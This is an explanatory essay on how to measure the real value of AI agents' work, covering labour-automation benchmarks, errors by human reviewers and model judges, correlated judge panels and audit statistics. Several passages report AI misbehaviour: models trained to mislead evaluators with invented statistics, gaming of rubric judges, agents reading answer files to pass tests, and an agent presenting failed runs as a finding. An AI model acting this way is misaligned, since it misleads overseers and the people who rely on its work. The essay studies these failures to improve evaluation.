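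The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

More generous test conditions may explain part of the rise. The agents originally had $30 and one hour for each project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The evaluation team had also added a second agent that criticised each draft until the first agent had improved it. These changes are reasonable for finding out what agents can do, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the models.

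Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But when nearly every project fails, raters can agree this often without being able to tell good work from bad. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

Evaluators also have to look beyond the most attractive file. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that the picture did not show. The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge overstated the acceptance rates of two newer models by a factor of two to three, which it attributes to the judge's difficulty using the software needed to inspect such files.

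In OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare an AI's work with a professional's and either choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and they cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment company prepares a quote for a customer.

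*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top GDPval score in February 2026 was 74%, with experts preferring the work of GPT-5.2 Pro in 60% of comparisons and declaring a tie in another 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was then about 4%. The tasks were so different that this gap doesn't show that clients are far stricter than experts. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and took professionals about seven hours on average, whereas the Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia projects that took 29 hours.

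The two proxies could differ widely even on the same work. Suppose an agent and an analyst each write reports on the same 100 suppliers, and a purchasing manager would accept 90 of the agent's. An expert might still prefer the analyst's version in 50 of those 90 cases and in all ten of the others. The agent would then have a 90% acceptance rate but win or tie only 40% of the comparisons. An agent's report can also win a comparison when neither report is fit for use. For example, if both reports on a supplier use the parent company's accounts by mistake, an expert may prefer the agent's because it is clearer.

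Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's could fail this test even if a client would gladly buy it at a lower price. The automation rate may therefore understate how much of the agents' work clients would accept.

Neither benchmark involves the client who needed the work. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how the organisers get evaluators to think like paying customers instead of judging by appearances. As in METR's maintainer study, the agents also get no feedback, which could make them look worse than they would be in practice. But they also don't have to write a complete brief, which is part of the work.

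The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects whose success becomes clear only over time, such as improving a website's search ranking. It would exclude the manufacturer's supplier forecasts for the same reason. A client can accept an advertisement on delivery without knowing whether it will attract customers.

### Time spent on repairs

Another approach is to ask people how much of the work they had to fix. "Workslop" is a popular term for AI-made material that looks finished but leaves its recipient to do the real work. In January 2026, the software company Workday surveyed 3,200 leaders and employees about AI. According to IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms*, about 37% of the time that AI saved went into rework.

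Both parts of this calculation are hard for respondents to estimate. To work out how much time AI saved, they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial did badly. To report rework, they have to decide whether it includes, for example, an hour spent checking figures that all turn out to be correct. Human drafts need corrections too, so measuring how much extra rework AI causes requires comparing the 37% with an equivalent figure for work done without AI.

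One person's time saving may also create work for someone else. An employee who produces a report with AI in ten minutes may truthfully describe a large saving, while a colleague spends the afternoon rewriting it. The colleague may not know that an AI wrote the report, and so may not mention the rewriting in a survey about AI.

Reported rework, like a count of reverts, also excludes faults that nobody notices. A fall could mean that agents have improved or that people have stopped reading carefully. The manufacturer would learn more by timing corrections to a random sample of reports, including some by human analysts, and then having an expert look for faults the buyers missed.

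### When the user sets the standard

An organisation can also test agents on its own work and judge them by the standard it applies to its staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this with 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

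A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the value, as one failure illustrates. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the agent had met most of the study's requirements, a reader would have come away with a false conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models in a further test met the employee standard.

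Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Leaving the task out lowers the models' overall scores. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, and this is probably the best evidence of value in the whole exercise, because the people who would suffer from bad charts decided to rely on the model.

For the manufacturer, each of these designs would answer a different question about the supplier reports:

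| Design | What the manufacturer would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grading by someone who has done the same work | Whether an analyst who has just investigated the supplier would approve the report | She may favour her own method, and a sound forecast can differ from hers |
| Disclosure | Whether a reader can trace the figures and repeat the calculations | The estimate may be useless even if every figure is traceable |
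| Client acceptance | Whether a purchasing manager would take the report as finished | The manager may not notice that it covers the wrong subsidiary |
| Expert preference | Whether an expert likes it at least as much as an analyst's report | Both reports may be unusable, or both may be good enough |
| Survey of rework | How much time buyers believe they spend on corrections | Unnoticed faults take no time to correct |
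| Adoption by the user | Whether the purchasing department chooses to rely on the reports | The department may rely on them because they are cheap, and learn of bad advice a year later |

Grading by an analyst who has investigated the same supplier is the most informative of these designs before the outcome is known, because she is the most likely to notice a missing fact. It also takes the most work, since she has to do the whole investigation first. The other designs take less work largely because the person judging the report knows less about the supplier.

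## How human reviewers and model judges err

Most supplier reports will go to a purchasing manager with a few minutes to spare or to a model judge, and few will reach an analyst who has investigated the same company. Managers and model judges both cost little to use, and both make mistakes. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of reports, but many of these mistakes follow a pattern, so they add up and agents can learn to exploit them.

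### What people miss

Readers in a hurry rely on shortcuts, so they tend to overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are confident, long or flattering, according to research cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of training against a reward model, makes this worse. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the second model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

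Only the researchers knew the right answers. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. After the model was trained, these evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, although the work was correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and the share of wrong programs from 30% to 48%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

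The trained models had become better at appearing correct. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students depended on their own tests, which those programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. The models are now old and the time limits were short, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents and professional reviewers. More recent studies of models trained on rubrics, discussed below, describe a similar problem with model judges. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study, who had spent months on the same questions, weren't misled by the agents' papers. Time and knowledge probably help reviewers avoid being misled, though two papers aren't enough to establish this.

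People also rely on an agent's own account of its work. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The evaluator could check the passage, but it was too long to read closely in three minutes. A supplier report may open with a note that the agent compared every figure with the audited accounts. A manager who believes the note has no reason to open the accounts, so it would be safer to show the manager the accounts before the note.

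Fatigue can raise the share of accepted reports that are bad, even if the reports stay the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are bad, and a reviewer who never rejects a good one catches 80 of the bad ones when fresh but only 50 when tired. Bad reports then make up 2.2% of those accepted (20 of 920) when the reviewer is fresh and 5.3% (50 of 950) when the reviewer is tired. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers left written comments less often as their workloads grew, but it's unclear from the records whether they were tired or were saving their time for risky changes.

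Even careful reviewers disagree about whether work is acceptable. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), coding agents converted data from eight published studies of mouse brains into a common format. Two people independently compared 1,236 of the agents' decisions, such as which neurons to leave out, with solutions that experts had written by hand, and rated whether each decision was acceptable. They agreed on 90% of the decisions, but they would have agreed on 78% by chance because they rated most decisions acceptable. Of the 218 decisions that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 95. A rejection therefore depends partly on who is reviewing, as it did when maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged.

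### From rubric to verdict

A model judge usually works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Software puts the rubric, the report and any background documents into a prompt. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the software combines the marks. For example, if a rubric gives two points each for sources and a clear estimate, and one for a section on debt, a report that lacks only the clear estimate scores three out of five. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

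*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure from several months of using model judges in production, mostly on commercial contracts and sometimes on code. Some judges responded to surface cues. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. Another praised a library's error handling as defensive when the code silently discarded every error. That judge had identified the relevant lines but misinterpreted their effect, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

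Other judges misapplied the standard. An agent reviewing a contract correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for missing a stray semicolon. In another case, the judge rejected a sound explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. A supplier report that correctly predicts a cash shortage could also fail if the term in the rubric is "liquidity risk".

The judge may also lack a fact it needs. If its prompt contains only the report, it can't detect that the accounts belong to the parent company. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) shows how much missing context can matter for agents that review and repair code. When a defect was visible in the code, each of three models working alone repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the code broke a project's rules about its architecture, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. With findings from an external checker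 that had the rules, they succeeded in 35 to 45. The missing rules may not explain the whole difference, because the checker also gave the agents the location of the problem. Wynter's company sells the checker. Agents working alone also usually edited code changes that contained no defect, which suggests that a request to find faults can itself produce false alarms.

A model judge's accuracy can also depend on whether it writes its explanation before its score. A language model generates text in order, so if it gives the score first, the explanation may only justify that score. Wahi rewrote a rubric for code quality over four rounds without improving the judge. He then required the explanation to come before the score, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original rubric had already matched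 25, and a model calibrated on human scores had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories.

Some errors come from the software that processes the judge's output. An automatic optimiser replaced one of Wahi's rubrics with a placeholder, and the judge returned text without scores. The software filled in a 3 for every missing score. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

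Judges can also favour models from their own family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models' answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A judge can therefore favour a related model because the two share mistakes, even if it doesn't recognise or prefer its own style.

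### How many faults judges catch

Zhang and Branson also used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to judge the same 1,236 decisions. Without the experts' solutions, the judges had to rely on the original paper, its code and the task description. The table treats the ratings of the first human evaluator, who flagged 159 decisions, as correct.

| Rater | Share of the 159 faults caught | Share of the rater's flags that were right |
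|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 60% | 62% |
| Claude Code, without the experts' solution | 28% | 34% |
| Codex, without the experts' solution | 56% | 28% |
| Claude Code, with the experts' solution | 72% | 34% |
| Codex, with the experts' solution | 86% | 29% |

Without the solutions, Codex caught nearly as many faults as the second person, but it wrongly flagged 234 acceptable decisions, compared with 59 for that person. Claude Code missed almost three-quarters of the faults. The judge in the supplier example falls between the two agents, rejecting 800 (47%) of the 1,700 reports that the analyst would reject. Some of the apparent misses in the benchmark may be mistakes by the first evaluator, but the second person faced the same standard and did better overall.

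Judges that had the solutions often marked a decision as wrong because it differed trivially from the expert's. Zhang and Branson attribute many of these judges' false alarms to such literal reading. This would be a nuisance for the manufacturer, because a report can reach a sound estimate by a different method from the analyst's.

### Judges that gather evidence

A judge can gather evidence as well as read what it receives. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that make checks, record the findings and use them to decide what to check next or what verdict to give. For a supplier report, such a judge might look up the company's registration number, find that the accounts belong to the parent company, download the subsidiary's accounts and recalculate the debt ratios. It would then have a reason to reject the report, one it could not have found by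 rereading.

Each check also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. It may examine an unimportant claim, find a poor source or misread a result, and then give a verdict that looks better supported than it is. A web page or document the judge opens may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Extra checks also take time and money, which reduces the judge's advantage over a human reviewer.

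The survey compares five of these systems with three reasoning models trained to judge without such checks. On RM-Bench, where a judge has to pick the better of two answers despite differences in style, one system that runs code scored 83.7%. The three reasoning models scored 70% to 74%, and the other four systems scored 50% to 67%. On JudgeBench, which uses answers that are objectively right or wrong, the best evidence-gathering system scored 66.7% and the best reasoning model 67.7%.

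This comparison doesn't show whether gathering evidence helps, because the systems use different underlying models and a judge can often choose between two finished answers without any outside information. Evidence should matter more when the decisive fact is missing from the prompt, as when a report covers the wrong subsidiary. But access to evidence isn't enough, since in the neuroscience benchmark Claude Code and Codex had the papers and code and still missed many faults.

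### When two checkers miss the same faults

A natural response is to add a second checker. If two judges each miss 20% of bad reports and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same reports, both still miss 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. Between these extremes, let p be the share that each judge misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

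p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both judges miss a bad report if their errors are independent, and the second is the covariance between their misses. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4, 10.4% of bad reports get past both judges. Adding the second judge therefore cuts the misses roughly in half, rather than by the four-fifths expected if the errors were independent.

Studies of language models have found correlations of about this size. Kim and colleagues examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (about 13% expected by chance). More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure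 of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Later research measured the effect on panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To express how much a panel is worth, he used a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges,

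n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but correlated errors leave a shared part that averaging cannot remove. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6.

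Two other studies used different tasks and judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a panel of ten judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied the labelling of product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. The last column of the table below applies the formula to two judges that each miss 20% of faults, assuming their misses are as correlated as their errors in general.

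| Study | Judges in the panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Faults that two such judges would both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 7.4% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 9.8% |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 10.3% |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one dataset (72.0%) and less accurate on two others. This comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that a narrow human majority rejected. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges, so a panel can be useful even if it helps far less than its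 size suggests.

Ignoring the errors that judges share can make a weak comparison look conclusive. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis treated the judges as independent. A manufacturer choosing between two vendors could make the same mistake by counting ten judges' votes as ten independent opinions.

Using a second judge from another company helps only a little. The average correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that having one family judge the other's work improved the results. Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's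 confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading and similar training, but the data could not show which was responsible.

People also make the same errors as one another and as models. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a language model that learned to satisfy a reward model also became better at misleading people, so a human reviewer and a model judge may both accept the same polished but wrong argument. Combining checks that use different evidence is safer. For example, a script that compares the company number in a report with the official register can fail, but not because the report is persuasively written.

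### Training agents on a judge's score

A judge's errors become more harmful once developers use its scores to train or select agents. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the score J into three parts,

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. Scoring each answer several times averages out much of the noise but leaves the bias. Since the bias depends on features of the text, a model can learn to produce them. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when B rises during training.

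Developers increasingly face this problem because rubrics let them train models on open-ended work. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models learned to satisfy the wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier case in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. A purchasing manager makes much the same mistake as that judge when trusting an agent's covering note.

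To detect whether a model is gaming its training judge, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both that judge and a stronger one from another model family. If one judge always scores half a point higher, the difference between their scores stays constant, so a growing difference suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's weaknesses. The method can't reveal a weakness that both judges share, because exploiting it would raise both scores together.

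Several remedies target the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training starts. Neither approach guarantees that the remaining criteria capture what the customer wants.

Wahi's production system shows that an optimiser can do damage even without training a model's parameters. Its optimiser repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. In the case described earlier, it learned which vocabulary the judge scored highly. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly objected to the contract, but the optimiser treated the objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A wrong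 label in a test set normally distorts one result, but this one changed how the agent handled later contracts.

Some agents found and used files containing the expected answers instead of doing the task. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' access to tools. One case had an absurd expected answer that no honest reviewer would give, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. Wahi now includes such "canary" cases in his tests and hides some cases from the optimiser. On his largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. That is encouraging, although 10.5 points is only two cases. A model judge graded the hidden cases too, so they could show whether the optimiser had memorised answers, but not whether it had learned to produce bad answers that the judge would pass.

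Wahi concludes that fixed rules should be able to overrule a model judge. He would let the judge advise on questions that no rule can settle, such as whether an instruction is too specific. This is sensible for checks like file access, but he says three of the eleven failures he lists have no mechanical solution, including judges that reject valid explanations with unfamiliar wording. His account comes from one developer's systems, without a controlled comparison, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

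### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A company may also use its own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

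Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models from the same provider, which is a reason for caution. But those judges marked multiple-choice answers, a very different task from deciding who led a piece of research, so the results don't show the size or even the direction of the error in the index. A constant tendency to give Claude too much credit would raise every month's figure and couldn't explain the growth. For rater error to explain the whole increase, the raters would have to wrongly credit Claude with about a quarter of the work in August and almost none in February.

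A smaller, more plausible error is that the ratings exaggerate how fast Claude's share grew. This could happen if Claude wrote more of the project records over those months and the raters relied on those records. Any change in the rating model would also make the months harder to compare. Researchers who know the projects could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, which would show how far their ratings differ from the model's. Even a perfect index would measure who led the work, not whether the work was valuable.

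### When judges match people

According to a survey by You and colleagues, model judges achieve nearly human quality on many open-ended tasks, which is why developers use them so widely. In the neuroscience benchmark, judges with the experts' solutions scored about 76% to 78% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faults caught and the share of acceptable decisions passed. The second human evaluator scored 77%. The judges caught more faults than the human but raised many more false alarms. They would be a poor choice for deciding which individual decisions to reject, but Zhang and Branson found them useful for comparing the average performance of different agents and prompts.

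The judges were equally capable in both conditions, but in one they had an answer to compare with, which reduced a difficult scientific judgement to whether two solutions differed in a way that mattered. Judges are also likely to be more reliable when the prompt contains every necessary fact and nobody has optimised the work for their approval. A judge could agree with human reviewers and still be unreliable. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators were wrong about 31% to 43% of the time even before the model was trained on human approval.

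The manufacturer could give its judge the analyst's own findings on 50 suppliers and use the judge to compare two agents that report on those suppliers. The judge would have no expert findings for the other 9,950 reports, so its performance on the 50 would probably overstate how well it judges the rest.

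## Estimating value from a small number of trusted checks

The manufacturer can roughly estimate the quality of all 10,000 reports by checking a few hundred picked at random, but not by checking 50 picked by hand. An *audit sample* is a subset of finished work that is selected by a known rule and given trusted checks. If every report is equally likely to be selected, the sample differs from the full set only by chance, and a standard formula gives the likely size of that difference.

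Suppose the manufacturer hires a new vendor, and the judge passes 8,000 of the vendor's 10,000 reports. The manufacturer picks 200 reports at random and pays a credit analyst a total of $48,000 to investigate those suppliers for three hours each.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 104 | 56 | 160 |
| Judge failed | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

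The analyst accepts 54% of the reports, so the proxy gap is about 26 percentage points. The false acceptance rate is 56 out of 160, or 35%.

Another sample of 200 would give a slightly different estimate. If p is the share that the analyst accepts and n is the number of audits, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 47% to 61%. Even 61% is far below 80%, so 200 audits are enough to show that the judge is too lenient, but not to distinguish this vendor from one whose reports are 57% acceptable. Halving the interval would take 800 audits.

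The same 200 audits would give almost the same interval for 100,000 reports as for 10,000, so the auditing needed per report falls as agents produce more.

### When an audit finds no faults

The formula fails if the analyst accepts every report, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. But a clean sample doesn't prove that every report is good. If a share f of all reports is bad, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample satisfies

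n × log(1 − f) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, log(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 clean checks, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of the reports are bad, or 150 out of 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 clean checks, or 9,000 hours of the analyst's time. Random audits are therefore a poor way to rule out rare but disastrous faults.

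The rule also assumes that the number of checks was chosen in advance. If the manufacturer audits several batches and reports only the clean one, the limit no longer holds. Someone who checks the results continually needs different methods, designed for tracking the gap over time.

### Adding the judge's marks to the audit

The audit estimate ignores the judge's marks on the other 9,800 reports. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use them without trusting them. The method takes the judge's average over all the work and corrects it by the average difference between expert and judge on the audited work. In the supplier example, the estimate is

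80% + (54% − 80%) = 54%.

The answer matches the one from the audit alone because the judge passed 80% of both the sample and the full set. The judge's marks change the estimate when its pass rates in the two differ by chance. Suppose the manufacturer had drawn 180 reports that the judge passed and 20 that it failed. If the analyst had again accepted 65% of the passed reports and 10% of the failed ones, she would have accepted 119 of the 200, or 59.5%. The judge's pass rate in this sample is 90%, ten points higher than in the full set, which suggests that the sample is unusually good. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those ten points and gives 49.5%.

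That correction is too large. Of the 10,000 reports, 65% of the 8,000 that passed and 10% of the 2,000 that failed are acceptable, for a total of 5,400, or 54%. A passed report is only 55 points more likely to be acceptable than a failed one, so if the share of passed reports in the sample is ten points too high, the analyst's acceptance rate should rise by only 5.5 points. Subtracting 5.5 from 59.5 gives the correct 54%. *PPI++* (2023) improves the original method by weighting the predictions according to their quality. In this example, it gives the judge a weight of 0.55 instead of 1.

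Neither version assumes that the judge is accurate. A lenient judge passes too many reports in both the audit sample and the rest, so the correction removes the bias on average. A judge whose marks are unrelated to quality leaves the interval wide but doesn't bias the estimate. The basic method does require that the audited and unaudited reports come from the same source and that the judge hasn't learned from the audited ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

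### How much the judge is worth

Let Y be 1 if the analyst accepts a report and 0 if she rejects it, and let J be the judge's verdict in the same form. If the judge has weight λ, the uncertainty depends mainly on how much Y − λJ varies between reports:

var(Y − λJ) = var(Y) − 2λ cov(Y, J) + λ² var(J).

In the audit, var(Y) is 0.248, var(J) is 0.16 and their covariance is 0.088. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error. The marks on the other 9,800 reports also add uncertainty, but too little to change these figures.

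| Method | Weight of the judge (λ) | var(Y − λJ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0 | 0.248 | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.232 | 3.4 points |
| The same with the weight tuned | 0.55 | 0.200 | 3.2 points |

Giving the judge full weight reduces the variance only if the covariance is more than half of var(J). For a judge that only passes or fails work, this means the experts' acceptance rate must be more than 50 percentage points higher for reports the judge passed than for reports it failed. The difference here is 55 points, so the gain is tiny. If it were 40 points, the manufacturer would get a wider interval than if it had ignored the judge.

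The best weight is cov(Y, J)/var(J). Substituting it into the formula leaves a variance of

var(Y) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the analyst's verdicts and the judge's. Since n audits divide this by n, they are worth as much as n/(1 − ρ²) audits without a judge. The gain can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many reports the judge marks. With ρ at 0.44, the factor is 1.24, and 200 audits do the work of about 248. The judge's 10,000 marks have therefore saved the manufacturer 48 audits, worth $11,520. For 200 audits to do the work of 2,000, the correlation would have to be 0.95.

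*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better with a pass-or-fail judge and a random audit sample, unless it also models how errors depend on the particular task. The paper also shows how limited the savings can be when evaluating new AI systems. If the judge agrees with the trusted check at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted checks needed.

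Suppose 90% of a system's reports are good and the judge agrees with the expert on 90% of them. If the judge catches every bad report and wrongly fails an equal number of good ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. But a judge that passes every report also agrees with the expert 90% of the time, and its marks provide no information. When failures are rare, a judge's marks can replace many audits only if the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the system does.

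The supplier example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the judge agrees with the analyst on 140 of 200 reports (70%) and only 54% of the reports are good. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a gain above two, but the correlation in this example limits the gain to 1.24. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system. If the judge made a fifth as many, the limit would be ten. A judge could be that accurate where checking is much easier than doing the work, for example because it has an answer key.

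A judge that usually agrees with experts can still be unreliable for comparing systems. With 85% agreement, it could overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so in the worst case only a measured difference above 30 points would show that one system is better.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail marks, the possible gain was below two, and often far lower, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of its verdict, helped somewhat. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's judges are more accurate, but the systems they judge have improved too, and the theorem depends on how the two compare.

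### Comparing two agents

A manufacturer often needs to know whether a new agent is better than the old one more than it needs to know exactly how good either is. It can have both agents report on the same suppliers. The manufacturer can then audit both reports for a random sample of those suppliers. This paired design removes much of the noise from the comparison, because an obscure supplier is hard for both agents.

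The judge's marks help less when comparing two versions of an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 SWE-bench issues, with test results as the reference. In a paired audit of 80 tasks, the judges' marks narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as auditing nine more tasks would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a judge has few differences to detect. The judge's errors would cancel out only if it misjudged both versions on the same tasks.

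The manufacturer might try to avoid a new audit by reusing the judge's pass rates from the supplier audit. In that audit, the judge passed 96% of the good reports (104 of 108) and 61% of the bad ones (56 of 92). If A is the share of good reports, the judge's overall pass rate should be 0.96A + 0.61(1 − A). Setting this equal to 80% and solving for A gives 54% again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a more elaborate estimator on the same two rates and can let them vary between groups of outputs. It notes that most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

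If a new agent's reports have a pass rate of 85%, the equation with the old error rates gives 68% good reports, an apparent improvement of 14 points. But if the new agent's bad reports are more convincing and the judge passes 70% of them instead of 61%, the true share of good reports is 57%. The equation divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, 0.35, so any unnoticed change in those rates has nearly three times the effect on the estimate.

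In Jiapeng Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Judges also accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. The data are observational and cover a narrow kind of work, but they are a good reason to audit each new agent's own output.

### Choosing which reports to audit

A manufacturer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by dividing the reports into groups, or *strata*, sampling each one and weighting the results by each group's share of all reports. If it audits 160 passed reports and 40 failed ones, the estimate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 10%, or 54%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. This result matches the tuned estimate above because both methods use the judge's verdicts in effectively the same way. Moving 13 audits from the failed group to the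 passed group, where the analyst's verdict is less predictable, would reduce the error only to 3.1 points. If the manufacturer cared only about the false acceptance rate, it should use all 200 audits on passed reports.

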